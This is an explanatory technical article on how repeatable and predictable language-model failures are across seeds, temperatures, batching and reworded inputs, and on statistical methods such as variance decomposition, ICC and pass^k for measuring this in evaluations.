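# How repeatable and how predictable are a language model's failures? Seeds, temperatures and similar inputs

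## Failure rates and individual decisions: two separate questions

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different responses. Developers and outside evaluators test these models by sending many requests and counting the failures. A failure may be a wrong answer, a refusal of a harmless question, compliance with a dangerous one, or the deletion of a file the user wanted. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of responses, and most published tests report it or its complement, accuracy.

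How often a model fails and whether it will fail on a particular request are different questions, and it may be possible to predict the answer to one but not the other. A model may fail on 20% of requests every week, although nobody can say in advance which ones. Another model may fail every time on one particular request, so its failure on that request is predictable, while its overall failure rate changes with the mix of requests people send.

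*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as one problem with current tests of agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and databases. The paper points out that an agent that fails on specific tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails equally often at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which members of the same group sent to the US standards agency NIST, explains that a company deploying an agent can fix or block the tasks it fails on if they form a fixed, identifiable set, but not if they change from run to run.

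### The vocabulary

Statisticians who study several factors at once often test every combination of them, which they call a factorial experiment. Each combination fills one cell in a table, which is why the university course notes *Factorial experiments* use the term "cell mean". For a language model, a cell is one model under one experimental condition, such as one version of a chat model answering questions about medicines under one set of standing instructions. Within the cell, the tester varies seeds, temperatures and superficially similar inputs.

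A seed is the number that fixes the random draws while the model generates text, so a new seed means new draws. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A configuration is a cell with the temperature and all other decoding settings fixed. Outputs can still vary at temperature 0, for instance because of how a provider batches incoming requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

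A training seed, unlike a sampling seed, fixes random choices during training, such as the starting values of the model's parameters. Changing it produces a different model and therefore a different cell. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) took RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and trained it further on 13 tasks, using five training seeds for each. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the five resulting models averaged 85.05% accuracy, with a standard deviation of under half a percentage point. Yet any two of them disagreed, on average, on about 5% of the questions, which means that roughly one in six of each model's errors was one the other model did not make. RoBERTa-large is tiny by current standards and the percentages may not carry over to newer models, but the results show that models with nearly equal average accuracy can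 give different individual answers.

The failure rate is the share of responses in a cell that count as failures. The per-input failure probability, p, is the chance that the model fails on one exact input when somebody runs it again in the same configuration. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, defines the same quantity for a fixed model, prompt and temperature, and estimates it as the fraction of failures when a prompt is sent up to 100 times. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use 1 − p, the probability of success on one input. An input with p = 0 or p = 1 has the same outcome every time, and the outcome is least predictable at p = 0.5. The expected failure rate of a configuration is the average of p over its inputs, so very different sets of p values can produce the same rate.

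An input family is a set of inputs that differ in wording, format or incidental detail but should receive the same decision. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" belong to one family, to use an example from Rabanser and colleagues.

### Three models with the same failure rate

Imagine 100 inputs and three models, each running in a single configuration and each with a failure rate of 20%.

- Model A always fails on the same 20 inputs and never on the other 80.
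- Model B fails on every input with probability 0.2.
- Model C always fails on 10 inputs, never fails on 70, and fails half the time on the remaining 20.

A and B are extremes. A real system is probably closer to C, which fails almost every time on a few inputs, almost never on many others, and some of the time on the rest.

Real test results do lean towards one extreme or the other. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models had about the same average score, roughly 83%. One set consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The averages don't show that the results varied in different ways. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question and their performance differed more from question to question,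 so the results leaned towards model A. The logic results leaned towards model B, with more of the variation coming from repeated attempts at the same question.

### Why single runs cannot tell the models apart

Suppose an evaluator draws inputs from a large stream in which the stable and unstable kinds occur in the same proportions as among the hundred, and runs each input once. The chance that the next response is a failure is:

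- for A, 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.20
- for B, 1.00 × 0.2 = 0.20
- for C, 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.20

Each input is fresh, so the outcomes are independent. Under all three models, the probability of a particular record of n outcomes with k failures is therefore 0.2^k × 0.8^(n−k). Each possible record has the same probability under A, B and C, so no calculation on the outcomes can favour one model over another. A million fresh inputs would determine the failure rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they would provide no more information than ten inputs about how stable the outcome is on any single input.

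Statisticians say that a mixture of this kind is not identifiable from single trials. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) gives a short version of the argument. If half the inputs fail with one probability and half with another, raising one probability and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the distribution of single outcomes unchanged. For example, with one run per input, a pool split evenly between failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 is indistinguishable from one split evenly between 0 and 0.4.

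The proof assumes that the evaluator records only outcomes and that the inputs are fresh. An evaluator who also records what the inputs look like might notice that every failure involves, say, a long table, and suspect something close to model A. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) makes the corresponding mathematical point that repeated observations are sufficient but not necessary to identify such a mixture. If the evaluator reuses the original hundred inputs, running each once, A produces exactly 20 failures, while B usually produces between 12 and 28. Even so, a count of 20 fits all three models, and a count of 23 rules out A only for an evaluator who already knew that A fails on exactly 20.

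Medicine has the same problem. If 60% of patients improve in a drug trial, it doesn't follow that the drug works for 60% of patients and not for the rest. *Responder despondency* (Senn, 2014) criticizes a US Food and Drug Administration chart that gave, for various diseases, the percentage of patients for whom drugs are ineffective. In asthma, regulators have sometimes counted a 15% improvement in lung function as a response, but a patient who improves by 14% and another who improves by 16% could easily swap results the next time. *Painful dichotomies* (Senn, 2016) gives an example in which the average headache lasts 2.97 hours with a placebo and 2.24 hours with paracetamol. These data are compatible with every patient having those same long-run averages. To find out whether some people respond better than others, researchers have to switch the same people between drug and placebo repeatedly,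 which they rarely do.

Language models are easier to test repeatedly than people are. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a model can produce independent answers to the same question repeatedly, whereas people cannot forget their previous thoughts and nobody can undo a medical treatment.

### What repeats add

A repeat here means running exactly the same input in the same configuration with a new seed. If the software behaves as intended, reusing the old seed would replay the old draws, and model B would look as steady as model A. Wang calls a fixed seed a brittle way to reduce noise, because it works only on the exact same model.

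With repeats the three models separate at once. These are the expected numbers of inputs out of 100:

| Model | Failures in one run | Two runs disagree | No failure in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 32 | 33 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 71 |

For B, the two runs disagree if one fails and the other succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For C, the runs can disagree only on the 20 unstable inputs, and they do so on half of those. The last column corresponds to a measure that Tironi and colleagues estimate, the probability that k attempts in a row all succeed. All three models have 80% accuracy in a single run, but B is far less likely than the other two to succeed five times in a row.

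Two runs were enough here because the evaluator had only three candidates to choose from. Without a list of candidates, two runs leave some ambiguity. A fourth model that never fails on about 73 inputs in 100 and fails three-quarters of the time on the other 27 would have the same 20% failure rate as C, and its two runs would also disagree on about 10 inputs in 100. A third run would reveal a slight difference, because C fails all three runs on 12.5 inputs in 100 on average and the fourth model on about 11. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the general rule that recovering K groups of inputs with different, unknown probabilities takes at least 2K − 1 runs per input, so two groups need three runs and three groups need five. The rule assumes an unlimited supply of inputs, and estimates from a real test set also carry sampling error.

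### A steady rate, a steady decision, a steady family

People who call a model "consistent" or "predictable" may mean that its failure rate repeats, that its decision on an exact input repeats, or that its decision stays the same across a family of similar inputs. One of these can be true when another is false, and papers do not always distinguish them.

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), for example, measures consistency by how little accuracy varies between runs at the same temperature, and treats high consistency as a sign of more predictable behaviour. High consistency does make accuracy more predictable, but not necessarily anything else, such as which inputs will fail. On a test of 10,000 inputs, model B's failure rate would seldom leave the range from 19% to 21%, yet every input would still have a one-in-five chance of failure. Adding inputs makes the failure rate steadier but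 doesn't change p. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" differently, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Repetition on an exact input separates A from B, and it can depend on the configuration. In tests of refusals by one Llama model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run agreed with the combined result of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

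But a model's decision can be the same on every rerun of an exact input and still change when the request is reworded. Suppose the 100 inputs are 20 requests, each in five wordings. Model A's 20 failures could be all five wordings of four requests, or one wording of each of the 20 requests. Reruns give identical results in both cases, but in the second, a user could run into a failure with any request. Testing for this takes some care, because comparing overall success rates can hide changes on individual tasks. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original wordings. If rewording turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the ratio is still 1.

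Which property matters depends on who is asking. An evaluator comparing how often two models fail needs the rate and its margin of error, and can fairly call A and B tied. An operator, the company running the model in a product, needs to find out what went wrong in one response that drew a complaint. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) calls reproducing a failure a prerequisite for root-cause analysis, and B's failures recur in only one rerun out of five, which complicates any later review. A user sends one request in their own words and usually sees one response, so a good average helps them little. Stability across the family matters most to them, because they do not know which wordings the developer tested. How much instability they can tolerate depends on whether anyone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably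 on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

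## Why the same input can produce different outputs

Most of the variation between runs of the same input is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and remains even at temperature 0.

### How the software draws a token

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the version that includes the temperature, T:

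P(i) = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Here y_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing by a small T widens those differences. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so greedy decoding does not use it.

One simple way to draw a token is to give each token a share of the range from 0 to 1, in proportion to its probability, and then generate a random number in that range. Suppose a model has two options, to refuse a request or to comply, with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. It refuses if the number is below 0.73 and complies otherwise. Reusing a seed repeats the random number, but the choice is certain to repeat only if the probabilities are also the same.

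The softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1 when the two logits differ by 1. In general, with a gap of 1, the less likely option has probability 1 / (1 + exp(1/T)):

| Temperature | Less likely option | More likely option | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0 (ideal greedy decoding) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

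### Lower temperatures make failures repeatable

Lowering the temperature pushes an input's failure probability p towards 0 or 1, depending on which response was already more likely. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.73 and complies with probability 0.27, the probability of refusal rises to 1 as the temperature drops. So p falls from 0.27 to 0 if the request is dangerous and compliance is the failure, but rises from 0.73 to 1 if the request is harmless and refusal is the failure.

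Lowering the temperature can make failures more repeatable without making them less frequent. A test set with equal numbers of these two kinds of input has an expected failure rate of 50% at every temperature in the table, but two runs differ on 39% of the inputs at temperature 1 and on only 7% at temperature 0.3.

Real test sets are not so evenly balanced, so changing the temperature can change the failure rate. Even lowering the temperature can raise it, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable outcome. Suppose the response to a dangerous request can open with "Sure" (probability 0.4), "I" (0.35) or "Sorry" (0.25), and that the model always complies after "Sure" and always refuses after the other two. At temperature 1, the model complies 40% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it always opens with "Sure" and therefore always complies.

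### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model computes each logit from a very large number of such sums.

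The same sums in the same order would produce the same rounding errors, so rounding alone doesn't explain why two runs differ. Language models usually run on GPUs, chips whose many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. This is a common explanation for the differences, but in Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues argue that it is not the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, and a language model's calculations normally avoid operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

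The article instead attributes the differences to batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in different orders for different batch sizes. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave many cores idle, so some kernels split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A server that received exactly the same traffic twice would produce the same outputs, but a user can't control the traffic, so sending the same request twice may produce slightly different logits.

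He's team tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 distinct responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the first difference between the responses did not involve an error.

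The team then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the team improved one of its kernels. The team had not put much effort into optimization, so the gap may shrink. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes keeping the fast kernels, checking their tokens afterwards and going back when there is a mismatch.

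Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only where the top two logits are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They computed 32,640 next-token predictions with each input alone and again in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all with a gap below 0.05 between the top two logits. When they ran the inputs alone a second time, nothing changed. Sampling at temperature 1 causes far more variation, since it would pick the runner-up 27% of the time even at a gap of 1.

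A quick check can miss the effect of batching. In one number format, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap at more than half of the steps for inputs of 256 tokens, but at none for inputs of 512. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced the same greedy response when run alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, but in a batch of 8 the response differed from the 58th token on. A tester who compared only the single request with the batch of 32 would have concluded that the output was deterministic.

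### Small differences grow in long outputs

Suppose a response involves 100 choices, and two runs that have agreed so far make the same next choice with probability 0.99. The chance that they agree on all 100 choices is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 choices, it is below 1%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often batching changes a response. Earlier work cited by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of greedy token choices. If every token carried the same risk, half of all responses would diverge within about 230 tokens at the lower rate and about 53 at the higher one. Near-ties are not spread so evenly in practice, but the two researchers also found frequent divergence, with 54% of responses to school mathematics problems differing somewhere between single and batched runs. They reduced this share to 38% by training the model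 to leave wider gaps between its top two logits, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Once two runs have produced different tokens, the model is continuing two different texts, so the probabilities of all later tokens can differ. Using the same seed doesn't make the runs match again, because the same random numbers now apply to different probabilities.

When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, there are many points at which two runs can diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study that ran such models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The responses diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens, and accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%. Batch-invariant kernels would remove only part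 of this variation, because their results still depend on the type of GPU. Runs of a coding agent can also diverge early, and the differences can carry forward because the result of each command becomes part of the input to the next step.

### Different text, same decision

Two runs can differ in wording and still reach the same outcome. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. One set asks whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-4o produced identical text in all ten runs on 46% of these questions, but gave the same answer on 99.6%. On college mathematics, it never produced identical text in all ten runs and gave the same answer on only half of the questions. Longer outputs tended to be less stable in both answers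 and wording. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Each paired test gives the same model the same prompt at temperature 0 under two batch conditions, and a scorer checks whether the response's label changes. Some prompts were about safety, such as harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Others were ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which served as a control. Without them, readers could mistake generally unstable answers for a safety problem.

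In the first round, on three small models, the automated scorer's label changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the control questions. One person then reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand for Kadadekar's paper and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model refused both times in different words. This lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%. That figure is uncertain because there was only one reviewer, but most of the apparent instability clearly came from the scorer.

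A second round with 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety prompts more than control questions. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, although these figures come from automated scoring without the same manual correction. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes from refusal to compliance by 159 to 81. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also changed their safety labels more often, with a correlation of 0.91. This correlation is useful to testers because comparing two texts takes much less work than judging them.

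Kadadekar also tested the cause by rerunning 55 of the candidate cases on the same hardware with standard and with batch-invariant kernels. The standard kernels produced 22 label changes and the batch-invariant ones produced none. This is good evidence that the order of the arithmetic caused these changes. It doesn't give a rate for other prompts, since the 55 cases had already changed once. All three models in this test were small, and Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or about temperatures above 0.

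### Background temperature

A user of a commercial model cannot inspect its kernels or choose the batch size, but can still measure how much the output varies at temperature 0. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose expressing this variation as a temperature. They imagine an ideal system with no rounding differences and ask how high its temperature would have to be for its outputs to vary as much as the real system's do at a nominal 0. The answer depends on the conditions under which the server is running, such as its load and hardware. The background temperature is the average over those conditions:

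T_bg = E_I[T_n(I)]

Here I stands for the running conditions and T_n(I) for the equivalent temperature under them.

No ideal system exists, so the researchers ran a small model on their own computers in the most stable setup they could manage. They gave it 200 questions and collected 32 answers to each at a series of temperatures from 0 to 1. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that were identical to the most common one. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature 0 and recorded the same share. Finally, they looked for the temperature at which the small model's distribution of shares was most similar to GPT-4.1 nano's.

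The best match was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, an average of 0.075. With only 30 questions per model, the values were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, because Claude gave the same answer to a given question every time.

Temperature is a reasonable analogy in one respect, because it mostly affects near-ties, as batching does. At a temperature of 0.075, sampling would almost never pick a runner-up that trailed by 1, but it would pick one that trailed by 0.05 about a third of the time. But the estimates are rough. They differ twofold between the two reference models, and they come from answers of at most 32 tokens. Under that limit, the 1,000 responses about Feynman would all have been identical, so the method would have assigned a background temperature of 0 to a system that produced 80 different texts at full length.

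Sampling makes a fresh random draw for every response, while batching selects one of a few possible orders for adding numbers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same pattern of errors with batches of 16, 32 and 64. Responses generated during a quiet hour might therefore all match and still differ from those generated at a busy time. Repeats spread over several days would be more likely to reveal this difference than repeats sent back to back.

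### What an API seed fixes

Some APIs let developers set a seed. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but controlling numerical differences requires deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving. If the logits shift slightly between two runs, a random number close to the boundary between two tokens can select a different token even with the same seed.

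The providers' documentation does not guarantee that the same seed will produce the same output. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference describes the seed as a beta feature and says that the system will make a "best effort" to return the same result. Responses can include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration, so a developer who records it can tell when a configuration change might have affected the output. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page also offers only a best effort, and warns that changing the model or temperature can alter the response even with the same seed. According to Microsoft's *reproducible output* page, requests that allow longer responses are generally less deterministic even with a seed, as one would expect if small differences accumulate.

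A seed also does not change p, the probability that a request fails. If a request fails with one seed and succeeds with another, a developer could keep the second seed and might never see that failure again on that exact input. The same request sent by a user without the seed would still fail with probability p.

Testers have even less control over some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related sampling settings, and notes that some values cause an error. Developers also cannot turn off the models' reasoning, although they can adjust the effort put into it. An older version of Anthropic's API reference allowed a temperature of 0 but warned that results would still not be fully deterministic. A tester who follows the new guide can still send the same input many times and count the failures,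 but cannot compare the results across temperatures.

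## How to design repeated runs and split the variance

To find out where a real system falls between models A and B, an evaluator runs every input several times, then works out how much of the variation in outcomes comes from rerunning the same input and how much from differences between inputs. The steps are:

1. Fix the cell and the configuration. Record the model version, the standing instructions, the temperature and the other decoding settings, and keep them the same throughout.
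2. Choose inputs that resemble the requests the conclusions will apply to, and note which ones belong to the same family.
3. Run each input K times, with a new seed for every response.
4. Label each response as a failure or a success.
5. Estimate p for each input by dividing its number of failures by K.
6. Split the variance of the outcomes into a between-input and a within-input part.

In step 3, a new seed for every response is safer than one seed for each pass through the inputs. If all the inputs in a pass share a seed, they also share the same random numbers, so their failures may be correlated. The formulas below assume no such correlation.

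### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and call the failure rate μ. The variance of a single outcome on a randomly chosen input is μ(1 − μ), which is 0.16 at a 20% failure rate. The law of total variance splits it in two:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term, Var(p), is the between-input variance. The second, E[p(1 − p)], is the within-input variance, where E is the average over inputs. They add up to the total variance, μ − μ², because Var(p) = E[p²] − μ² and E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²]. Miller (2024) applied this decomposition to language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Wang, building on Miller's work, calls the between-input part data noise and the within-input part prediction noise.

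The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-input share of the total:

ICC = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)]

It leads directly to the chance that two runs disagree. On an input with failure probability p, one run fails and the other succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p). The average over all inputs is twice the within-input variance, and the within-input variance is a share 1 − ICC of the total. Therefore:

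P(two runs disagree) = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC)

For model C, only the 20 unstable inputs contribute to the within-input variance, which is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.16, so the between-input variance is 0.11 and the ICC is 0.11 / 0.16 = 0.69. The table gives the same quantities for all three models, and the standard deviation of the failure rate across runs of 100 inputs, in percentage points.

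| Model | Between-input variance | Within-input variance | ICC | Two runs disagree | Standard deviation, same inputs | Standard deviation, fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 32% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 10% | 2.2 | 4.0 |

When a run repeats the same 100 inputs, the failure rate varies only because of within-input variance, so its standard deviation is √(within-input variance / 100). Between-input variance also contributes if each run uses fresh inputs, and the standard deviation is then 4.0 points for every model.

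### Estimating the split from a few runs

An input's true failure probability, p, is unknown, and the share of failures in a few runs is a noisy estimate of it. Model B has the same p on every input, but in five runs it will fail twice on some inputs and not at all on others. An evaluator who ignored this noise would wrongly conclude that some inputs are harder than others.

Writing p̂ for the observed share of failures, the corrected estimates are:

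within = average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K / (K − 1)

between = variance of p̂ across inputs − within / K

With five runs of model B, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) should come out at about 0.128, and multiplying by 5/4 restores the true 0.16. The variance of p̂ should be about 0.032, and subtracting 0.16 / 5 brings it to the true value of 0. Without the corrections, the ICC would appear to be 0.2. (If the corrected between-input estimate comes out slightly negative, as it sometimes will when the true value is near 0, the usual practice is to report 0.)

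Adding inputs does not remove this bias, because every input contributes the same error. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per question from each of two models. Even with 2,000 resampled questions, the uncorrected estimate of how much the gap between the models varied across questions was typically off by about 70%.

Some evaluators calculate the standard deviation of the K overall scores. This is correct on average, but it ignores the question-level results, so an estimate from five runs rests on only five numbers. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the estimate from question-level results. Evaluators should therefore save the outcome of every response as well as the totals.

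### Two margins of error

An evaluator may want to know how often the model fails on these particular inputs, or how often it would fail on the wider stream of requests they came from. For N inputs with K runs each, the variance of the measured failure rate is:

- for these inputs only: within / (NK)
- for the wider stream: (between + within / K) / N

More runs per input can make the variance of estimated performance on the tested inputs as small as the evaluator likes. For estimated performance on the wider set of inputs they were drawn from, more runs cannot push the variance below the between-input variance divided by the number of inputs tested, because even perfect knowledge of 100 inputs leaves uncertainty about the rest. NIST warns that common analyses of test results can conflate different notions of performance, and performance on the tested inputs is easy to confuse with performance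 on the wider set.

A frequent mistake is to treat every run as a separate input. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities spread between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the correct 7.3 points for the wider population of tasks. The mistaken figure kept shrinking as they added runs per task, although there were still only 20 tasks.

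Treating related inputs as independent also makes the standard error too small. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If 100 inputs are 20 requests in five wordings each, the evaluator should likewise treat the request as the unit of analysis.

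Small test sets need extra care even when the inputs are unrelated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rely on a normal approximation, are inadequate below a few hundred data points. An estimate of "20% plus or minus 8 points" from 100 inputs is therefore only a rough guide.

### Measures of consistency and their traps

Papers on repeated runs use several measures besides the ICC, and some of them change with the number of runs. This table gives the expected values for models B and C. Model A scores 0 on flip rate and 1 on the other two, whatever the number of runs.

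| Measure | Model | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Flip rate | C | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Majority agreement | B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Majority agreement | C | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Outcome consistency | C | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

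The flip rate is the share of inputs whose outcome changes at least once across K runs. If p is the chance of success on each run, an input flips with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, which grows with K unless p is 0 or 1. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of runs, and two studies can be compared only if they used the same number. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved, and these groups also depend on the number of runs. With more runs, tasks can move into the inconsistently solved group even though the agent has not changed.

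Majority agreement is the share of responses to an input that carry the most common label. *The Instability of Safety* calls it the Safety Stability Index. With one run it is always 1, and with a few runs it tends to be too high, especially for inputs near p = 0.5. The index cannot fall below 1/2 with two labels, or below 1/3 with the three that the paper uses (refuse, partial and comply). The paper's main index pools 20 responses from four temperatures and five seeds, so it mixes the effect of changing the temperature with that of rerunning the same configuration. The paper also reports each temperature separately.

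Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by calculating (2p̂ − 1)² for each task and taking the average. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the true value is 1 minus four times the within-input variance, or 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. The measure therefore contains the same information as the disagreement rate on a different scale. It makes models look too steady, and the bias can be large. With five runs, the measured shortfall from 1 is on average only four-fifths of its true size. Multiplying the shortfall by K / (K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task, corrects this. The bias doesn't change the expected ranking of models tested with the same number of runs. According to the paper's acknowledgements, an earlier version misstated the calculation, so anyone reusing the measure should take the formula from the later version.

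Two more measures count successes over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks such as programming, where a user can run tests and keep any attempt that passes. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For five attempts they are:

| Model | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
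| B | almost 100% | 33% |
| C | 89% | 71% |

The difference between the two columns is the flip rate over five runs. Neither column measures consistency alone, because both also depend on how often the model fails. A model that fails on the same 67% of inputs in every run and passes the rest would have the same pass^5 as B, although its decisions never change. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, which is accuracy, and for too often computing it from a single run.

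Together, pass@k and pass^k can show what has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Average success rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in five areas of business. Pass^k also rose, but pass@5 did not change significantly and pass@20 was almost identical. This suggests that the training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

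The obvious estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power k, but it is too high on average. For a task that succeeds half the time, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but this estimate averages 4.8% with 20 runs. An unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the business tasks, uses the biased version because the unbiased one is 0 for any task with fewer than k successes. That is reasonable for displaying individual tasks, but the unbiased version is better for an average over many tasks, because its zeros are offset by higher values on other tasks.

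### How many runs for each input

The right K depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose there is money for 500 responses, and the aim is to estimate the failure rate on the wider stream. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 inputs, one run each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 inputs, five runs each | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

New inputs are never worse than repeats for this purpose, and usually better. Repeats become useful when no new inputs are available, as with a fixed benchmark. Miller suggests increasing K until the within-input variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-input variance, after which further runs achieve little. In Miller's example, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four runs cut it by half and six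 by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

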